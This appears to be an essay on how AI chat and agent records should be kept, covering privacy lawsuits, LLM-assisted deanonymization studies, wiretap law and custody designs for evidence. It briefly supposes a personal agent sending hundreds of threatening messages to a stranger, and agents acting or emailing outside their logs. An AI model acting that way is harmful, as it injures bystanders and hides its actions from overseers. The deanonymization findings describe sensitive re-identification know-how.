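Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026. They allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent and that OpenAI misled people about their privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Cox's reporting supports the claim that contractors read chats, but not the figure of millions. On the separate question of consent, OpenAI can cite its published policies. No court has ruled on the allegations.

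Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that the EU's top court has placed the duty to inform users on the company that collects the data. OpenAI therefore can't leave that duty to its contractors, whatever its contract with them says.

### Why removing names may not be enough

Suppose the man with the headaches also mentions that he teaches chemistry and has twins. A filter removes his name, email address and telephone number but leaves these facts. If a region has *N* adults and a fraction *f<sub>i</sub>* of them fits each fact, the expected number of people who fit them all is

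*N* × *f*<sub>1</sub> × *f*<sub>2</sub> × *f*<sub>3</sub>

as long as the facts are unrelated. In a region of one million adults, if one in 5,000 teaches chemistry, one in 50 has twins and one in 20 has a seriously ill mother-in-law, the result is 0.2. The man is then probably the only match. A stranger might struggle to check all three facts, but a colleague could recognise him at once.

AI agents have made it easier for a stranger to work out who is speaking in an anonymous transcript. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li tried to identify people from interviews that Anthropic had conducted using an AI interviewer and published without names. Li used ordinary AI models with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific pieces of research, and in some cases to one person. Scientists are unusually easy to trace because they publish their work, so the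 rate for other users could be much lower.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They removed identifying details from the accounts of people who post on Hacker News, a technology forum, then tried to match them to LinkedIn profiles. Their method identified up to 68% of the people when nine in ten of its matches were correct, while the best older method identified almost none. The researchers could only check matches for people who had publicly connected their two accounts, and such people may be less careful about privacy than others.

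Google and Anthropic separate chats from account details before human review, which stops a reviewer from looking up the user. Li's results suggest that this separation protects users much less once the text leaks. The same weakness affects the de-identified sample that OpenAI had to give The New York Times and other news organisations, although a court order limits who may read it.

### Customer service calls and wiretap law

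A customer who calls a retailer and reaches an AI agent may also be talking to the company that supplies the agent. California's Invasion of Privacy Act lets people sue over secret listening and claim $5,000 per violation. The retailer can't eavesdrop on its own call, but the supplier's liability depends on whether it is the retailer's tool, like a tape recorder, or a separate listener who needs the caller's consent.

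Federal judges in California have used two tests. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a judge treated a software supplier as a tool because nobody alleged that it had used the data for its own purposes. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge asked only whether the supplier was capable of using the data for its own purposes.

*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) applied the capability test to AI customer service. People who had called companies such as Verizon and Hulu alleged that Google's software had listened to and transcribed their calls. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed because the callers alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its models, whether or not it had. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), another judge allowed a similar claim over telephone orders to a Domino's restaurant. Both judges had to accept the allegations as true at this stage, so neither decided whether a supplier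 had broken the law.

The capability test doesn't require suppliers to delete every call. A supplier that keeps recordings only for the retailer, with a contract and technical limits that prevent any other use, has a stronger case for being treated as a tape recorder, and the customer still has evidence of what the agent promised. But 10,000 callers could together claim $50 million, so a supplier worried about liability may prefer to store nothing. Telling callers who is recording them and why before the conversation starts would protect the supplier and give it less reason to avoid keeping recordings.

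OpenAI faces a wiretap suit over its own website. In May 2026 Amargo Couture, a Californian, alleged that tracking code in ChatGPT had sent users' queries and identifiers to Meta and Google, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026). OpenAI asked the judge in August to dismiss the case. It argued that its terms and privacy policy tell users that their prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports. A similar complaint against Perplexity, an AI search company, produced no ruling because the plaintiff withdrew it, according to Futurism's *Privacy Who?*

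OpenAI's defence could hurt its users in other cases. Judge Rakoff relied on similar wording in Anthropic's privacy policy when he held that Bradley Heppner's chats with Claude were not confidential. The more broadly a company describes its right to share chats, the more easily a user's opponent can argue that the user never expected privacy.

### What each protection costs in evidence

| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves exposed | Evidence lost |
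|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter retention | Thieves, staff and courts reaching old chats | Recent chats and copies held elsewhere | Everything past the limit, including proof of harm that appears late |
| Redaction | Readers seeing names, numbers and other marked details | People whom the remaining facts identify | Any removed fact that explains why an answer was wrong |
| Encryption with keys held by the user | Staff, or thieves who copy the stored files, reading the text | The user's device, and the text while the model processes it | The whole chat, if the user loses the key, dies or refuses to unlock it |
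| Separate storage of identity and content | Someone with only one of the two stores seeing who wrote what | Text that identifies its author | Little, until the company deletes the link between the stores |
| Logged staff access | Staff snooping unnoticed | Chats that staff have permission to read | None; the log is extra evidence |
| Aggregate analysis | Staff reading individual chats to study trends | The original chats, if the company keeps them | Individual cases and rare errors, if the company keeps only the totals |

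Storing names separately from chats and logging access protect privacy with the least loss of evidence, so companies have little excuse for not using both. They work best together. For example, a company could require a case number before anyone reconnects a chat to a name, and show the user a log entry each time that happens. Christakis recommends telling users when a conversation goes to human review, or at least letting them see a log of the kinds of access.

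Encryption keeps more people from reading the transcripts, but it can leave an injured person's family without a record they can read. Adam Raine's parents found his chats on his devices. If only he had held the key, neither they nor OpenAI could have read the copies OpenAI stored.

Aggregate analysis suits questions about how people use a product. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations and group them by subject, and leaves out groups that are too small. But if a company omitted every group with fewer than 1,000 users, an error that injured 40 people would not appear in the results.

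Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for chats about health and other sensitive subjects. The company would not use these chats for training or advertising, would delete them quickly, and would let staff read them only in exceptional, documented cases. Parts of the idea are practical, since Apple and Meta already run some AI features on protected hardware designed to keep even the company from reading the data. Because people might use the mode to hide abuse, Christakis would limit the subjects it covers and keep automated checks for serious danger.

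Quick deletion is the weak point of the proposal, because harm from medical advice can take months to appear. A sealed chat should come with an encrypted copy that the user can keep for longer. The copy would also need a signature or timestamp from the company, or the company could dispute it later.

### One redacted health detail

Suppose the man with the headaches tells the chatbot that he takes warfarin, a blood thinner, for a clotting disorder. The chatbot suggests ibuprofen and doesn't tell him to see a doctor urgently. Ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding in people who take warfarin, and a headache that lasts for weeks can be a sign of bleeding in the head. He later goes to hospital with a brain haemorrhage. The table shows three ways the company could have stored his sentence about warfarin.

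| Stored text | What a reader learns about him | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "I take warfarin for a clotting disorder" | His drug and his condition | The chatbot had the crucial fact and gave dangerous advice anyway |
| "I take [removed] for [removed]" | That he takes something for some condition | The advice may have been reasonable or dangerous |
| "I take [a blood thinner] for [removed]" | The type of drug | The chatbot had the crucial fact, though not which drug or why he took it |

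The second version protects him best if the database leaks. It also hides the company's mistake, because ibuprofen is an ordinary suggestion for a headache. An investigator could ask the man what he had typed, but he might have died, and otherwise the case would depend on his memory.

The third version works better for routine review, but only if the filter correctly labels warfarin as a blood thinner. The filter may also remove details that turn out to be just as important, such as his age, his kidney function or the dose he mentioned. The company should therefore give reviewers the redacted text and keep the original encrypted for a limited time. It should unlock the original if he asks for it or reports harm, or if a court orders it to.

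## Who should hold the record: the company, the user or a third party?

In the warfarin example, the company would hold the redacted text, the encrypted original and the key that decrypts it. It would also be the defendant if the man sued. The user, both the user and the company, or an independent third party could hold the record instead. Each choice changes who can tamper with the record and who has to ask whom for a copy.

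### Five arrangements

In split custody, the company keeps the conversation, and the user or an outside service keeps a signed hash of it, a short code that can be used to detect any later change to the text.

| Arrangement | Who could alter the record | Who could lose it | Who could withhold it | Who could expose it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider or deployer | The company | The company, often through routine deletion | The company, until a court orders disclosure | Its staff, contractors or hackers | The company |
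| User | The user | The user, with a phone or a key | The user or their heirs | Anyone who gets into the device | The user |
| Copies for both | Either side, but the copies would then differ | Only both sides together | Neither side from the other | A leak on either side | Mostly the company |
| Independent custodian | The custodian | The custodian, for example if it goes bankrupt | The custodian | A leak there could affect many companies' users | Companies, users or taxpayers |
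| Split custody | The company, but the fingerprint would no longer match | The company | The company | The company; the fingerprint reveals little | The company, plus a small cost for fingerprints |

### Leaving the record with the company

Companies hold the records of most conversations today, and Ezell and colleagues would have developers and deployers keep full logs for investigators. This is the cheapest arrangement, because the company needs much of the log to run its service anyway. The record also survives if the user loses their phone or dies. But the company controls evidence that could be used against it, which Xing and colleagues call an "evidentiary asymmetry".

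The best argument for having the company hold the record is that regulators can find the company and enforce rules on it. EU investment firms already keep records under such rules. Under MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, firms must record calls and messages about clients' orders, including conversations that the parties intend to lead to an order (ESMA, 2017). They must tell clients about the recording and give them the records on request. According to *Recording of telephone conversations and electronic communications* (2016), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, clients can also request internal conversations in which staff discussed their order. Firms keep the records for five years, or seven if a regulator asks. ESMA says they may charge for access unless national law forbids it.

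A similar rule would suit the retailer's agent. It would apply to promises about money instead of orders, and the agent's tool calls and reasoning trace are the nearest equivalent of conversations among staff. The rule should leave out the access fee, because a $50 charge for evidence about a $180 refund would deter many people.

The comparison with investment firms fails for private conversations because a firm can usually tell which calls concern an order, whereas nobody could have known in advance which of Adam Raine's messages would matter after his death. A company under the same recording duty would therefore have to record everything and keep it for years. Investment firms also need a licence and answer to a regulator that can ask for the recordings, while most retailers have no supervisor who would notice a missing chat log.

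### Giving the record to the user

In *Right to History*, published in February 2026, Zhang argues for keeping the record on the user's own machine. People already have a right to see data that companies hold about them, and Zhang wants a matching right to a complete, verifiable record of everything AI agents do on a person's own hardware. Zhang's prototype, PunkGo, is a small trusted program that checks and records each action an agent takes.

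The program also counts every action against a budget, so one runaway agent can't take over the system. If the user wants to approve actions of a certain kind, the program holds them until the user answers, and logs the request and the answer. A refused request still uses a fifth of the budget set aside for it, which limits how often an agent can ask the user for approval. The user can export the log for any period, with proofs that other people can check independently.

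To test the log, Zhang changed one of five stored entries without going through the program, and the proof for that entry failed. In another test, the program blocked five of 20 actions, and the log contained all 15 that were permitted. A typical action took about one millisecond. The prototype handled about 400 actions a second, which is plenty for one person, but it slows down as the log grows because it reloads all the earlier hashes for each new entry. Zhang gave up on a test with 100,000 entries, which an agent taking 1,000 actions a day would produce in just over three months.

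The log is less complete than the name "Right to History" suggests. It doesn't record blocked actions, so an investigator could not see that an agent had repeatedly tried to exceed its permissions. Agents run commands themselves and then report the results to PunkGo, which checks the form of each report but not whether it is true. Other software has to stop agents from acting without reporting. The log holds hashes of a command's input and output, so the user has to keep the text separately. PunkGo also can't record what a hosted agent, such as one of OpenAI's Dots, does on the company's computers.

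In a dispute with a company, the biggest weakness of a log kept on the user's own machine is still that the user can rewrite it. PunkGo can export signed roots of its Merkle tree, but someone else has to keep them, so even this kind of record needs some help from a third party.

US law gives people control of one kind of machine record. Most modern cars have an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed around the time of a crash. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Report 114-147* noted that no federal standard settled who owned this data. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gave ownership to the car's owner or, for a leased car, the lessee. With some exceptions, anyone else needs that person's consent or a court order to access it. The law firm Hirst Applegate points out that the act requires the consent of "an owner", who need not have owned the car at the time of the accident.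 Someone who buys the wreck could apparently consent to releasing data about the previous owner's driving. A law on chat records should avoid this by giving control to the person who had the conversation, even if someone else later owns the phone.

The comparison has two other problems. The act covers a short period before and during a crash and excludes audio and video, according to Amundsen Davis, another law firm. A few seconds of speed readings are far less revealing than months of conversation. A text file is also much easier to edit than a driver's crash recorder.

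User custody gives the most privacy from companies, but anyone the user harms has to rely on the user for evidence. A court could order the user to hand over the record, provided the user hasn't already destroyed it. Courts routinely order people to hand over diaries and phones, and Utah law allows the release of car data when the rules of civil procedure require it in a claim over an accident.

### Copies for both sides

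If the retailer emails the customer a full transcript when the chat ends, neither side can withhold it from the other. If both sides sign it, as in Xing and colleagues' design, neither can plausibly present a different version later. For an ordinary refund, the retailer's signature on the email would be enough.

Separate copies are most useful when different systems wrote them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a dispute over an agent's emails. For one email, the logs of the agent, the permission server and the mail gateway match, and the permission server recorded the user's approval, so an investigator can conclude that the email followed the rules. In another case, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its log, someone may have removed the entry, or a person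 may have used the same account. The investigator can't tell which, but without the gateway's record nobody would have known about the fourth email.

A second copy could also be stolen or, for some people, read by a violent partner at home. Most chatbots already show past conversations in the user's account, so an automatic copy often adds little risk. It adds more when the user has deleted the history or used a temporary chat. Companies should send copies of transactions by default and copies of personal conversations only when the user asks.

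### An independent custodian

An independent custodian would have no stake in the dispute, and several proposals give an outsider part of this role. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an agent's ordinary log to a logbook kept by an aircraft's own crew. People trust a flight recorder more because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. Under the proposal, protected hardware would attest to the software that writes the log, and an independent party would check the result. The company's system would still write the log, so the proposal provides independent checking more than independent custody.

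*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) adds financial compensation for users. The company behind an agent publishes promises that software can check and puts money in escrow. A user who suspects a broken promise asks a verifier to review the agent's logs, and receives the money if the verifier agrees. In tests, the system detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained them. It would work better for a promise never to spend more than $200 than for a promise to treat a suicidal user with care.

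Air accident investigation has the most developed rules for an independent body that handles sensitive recordings. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the National Transportation Safety Board may not publish a cockpit recording, but it must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. A party to a lawsuit can get the recording only if a judge reviews it privately and finds that the transcripts already available don't give the party enough information for a fair trial, and that the recording is necessary. The judge must then restrict its use to that case, and any part that becomes evidence stays under seal. No part of the board's report on an accident can be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages from that accident.

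Two of these rules would improve the handling of chatbot records. A fair-trial test would have required Judge Wang to ask whether the news organisations needed all 20 million ChatGPT conversations, as well as whether the conversations were relevant. If a neutral body had chosen which of Adam Raine's messages to publish, the public would not have had to rely on extracts picked by his parents' lawyers or totals picked by OpenAI's lawyers. The ban on using reports in damages suits would be harder to justify. It may help investigators get frank answers, but it could deprive a family of the only independent analysis of a log they can't interpret themselves.

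Pilots, however, speak as professionals at work, and the recorder soon overwrites what they say, whereas people talk to chatbots at home about their marriages and illnesses. Aviation is also a weaker precedent for permanent storage by a third party than the flight recorder comparison suggests, because the airline carries the recorder on every flight and investigators take it only after an accident.

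An independent custodian doesn't need to hold any transcripts until someone reports serious harm. It could then preserve a copy of the relevant account, which would cost far less than storing everyone's chats. Waiting for a report also helps to answer the main objection to a custodian, which is that gathering intimate conversations from many companies in one place would make it an obvious target for thieves and governments. Companies could fund the custodian through a levy, but a regulator should appoint it, because a custodian that companies choose and pay has a reason to please them.

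### Split custody

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a form of split custody for personal agents. When an agent contacts a service such as a shop, the shop signs a receipt for what it received and how it responded. The shop then encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and places it in a public log. The receipt contains hashes of the request and the reply, so someone still has to keep the text. Neither the agent nor the company that runs it can forge the receipt, because neither has the shop's signing key.

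Receipts need very little storage or computing time. Each one takes up 467 bytes, and creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests, not counting the time to send it to the log. A retailer that issued one for each of 1,000 chats a day would produce about 170 MB of receipts a year.

The design has several gaps. An owner who loses the key can't read any past receipts, and neither can the family of an owner who dies without passing the key on. The public log hides the receipts' contents but shows which service signed each one and which belong to the same authorisation. The log's operator could also withhold some receipts without the owner knowing. Most importantly, shops have little reason to sign evidence that customers could use against them, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

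Split custody also lets the company delete the conversation, and nobody can rebuild the text from its hash. A customer who has only the hash can prove that a chat took place and expose an altered transcript, but cannot prove that the chat contained a promise. A law could require the company to keep the text for the whole complaint period. If the company then could not produce a text that matched the hash, a court could presume that the customer's account was true.

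### Three cases

The first two cases are the coffee machine refund and the death of a user in crisis, both described earlier. For the third, suppose that a personal agent seeking the refund mistakes a stranger for the shop's manager and sends the stranger hundreds of threatening messages.

| Arrangement | Disputed refund promise | Death of a user in crisis | Personal agent harms a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
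| Provider or deployer | The retailer controls the evidence against it | The chats survive, but the family may have to sue for them | A log probably exists, but the stranger doesn't know whom to ask |
| User | The customer has the promise, but the retailer can call it fake | The family can read the chats if they can unlock the device and the user kept them | The agent's owner can delete the evidence |
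| Copies for both | Works well, especially if the retailer signs | The family has two places to look | Both holders may prefer to stay silent |
| Independent custodian | Reliable, but a review could cost more than $180 | Works well if clear rules govern the family's access | Works best, if the custodian can find the right log |
| Split custody | Works if the retailer still has the text | The family can detect changes but still needs the company's copy | The stranger can check a log but can't obtain one |

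A second copy can matter a great deal to a family, as the contrast between Adam Raine's parents and Suzanne Adams's estate shows.

The next table rates the arrangements more generally. The ratings are rough judgements and assume that the law stays as it is.

| Arrangement | Availability | Integrity | Privacy | Cost | Fairness to the weaker party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider or deployer | Fair | Poor | Fair | Low | Poor |
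| User | Fair | Poor without an outside fingerprint | Good | Low, but takes effort | Good for users, poor for people they harm |
| Copies for both | Good | Good if both sides sign | Fair; poor in an unsafe home | Low | Good for users, poor for outsiders |
| Independent custodian | Good | Good | Poor if it stores everything, fair if it steps in after harm | High | Good |
| Split custody | Fair | Good | Fair | Low | Fair |

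No arrangement works well in all three cases, so the default should depend on the kind of conversation. A shop's agent should give the customer a signed copy, which costs almost nothing and settles most arguments about what the agent promised. For private conversations, split custody is a better default. It makes tampering detectable without putting another readable copy in the home, and an independent custodian can freeze the company's copy after a death or serious injury. The owner of a personal agent should not have sole control of its log, because a victim may need to hold the owner responsible.

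### Access for people outside the conversation

The stranger in the third case needs access to the record more than custody of it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers. Forty clearly showed which tools an agent used, and 37 clearly described a record of its actions. Only one clearly explained how a person could challenge an action, and it was about AI design in general, not a particular agent. One researcher did most of the classification. Companies may also have procedures that they don't publish, but an injured stranger can't use those.

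Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each consequential action an identifier and letting different people see different parts of the same record. An auditor would see the agent's permissions and the policies in force. An affected outsider would see only the action that involved them, the authority the agent claimed, the organisation responsible and a way to get a correction. If a dispute began, the company would keep the evidence for longer. The customer with the coffee machine could use this system to find out which refund rule the agent had applied and who could review the decision.

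The stranger needs some way to get the identifier. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of agents, which would let an organisation check whom an agent acts for and what that person has authorised. The customer would also get a verifiable record of what the agent did in their name. If messaging services accepted only registered agents, they could attach an identifier to every threatening message. But people would then have to reveal who they were even to have an agent ask a shop about its opening hours.

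The planted markers that Chocron and colleagues propose avoid this constant disclosure, because nobody searches the logs until someone reports harm. The provider also records each search request so that others can check for misuse. The stranger would not see the log itself, but the authority could pass on the entries showing who received the threats and which instruction led to them, and leave out anything else the owner told the agent.
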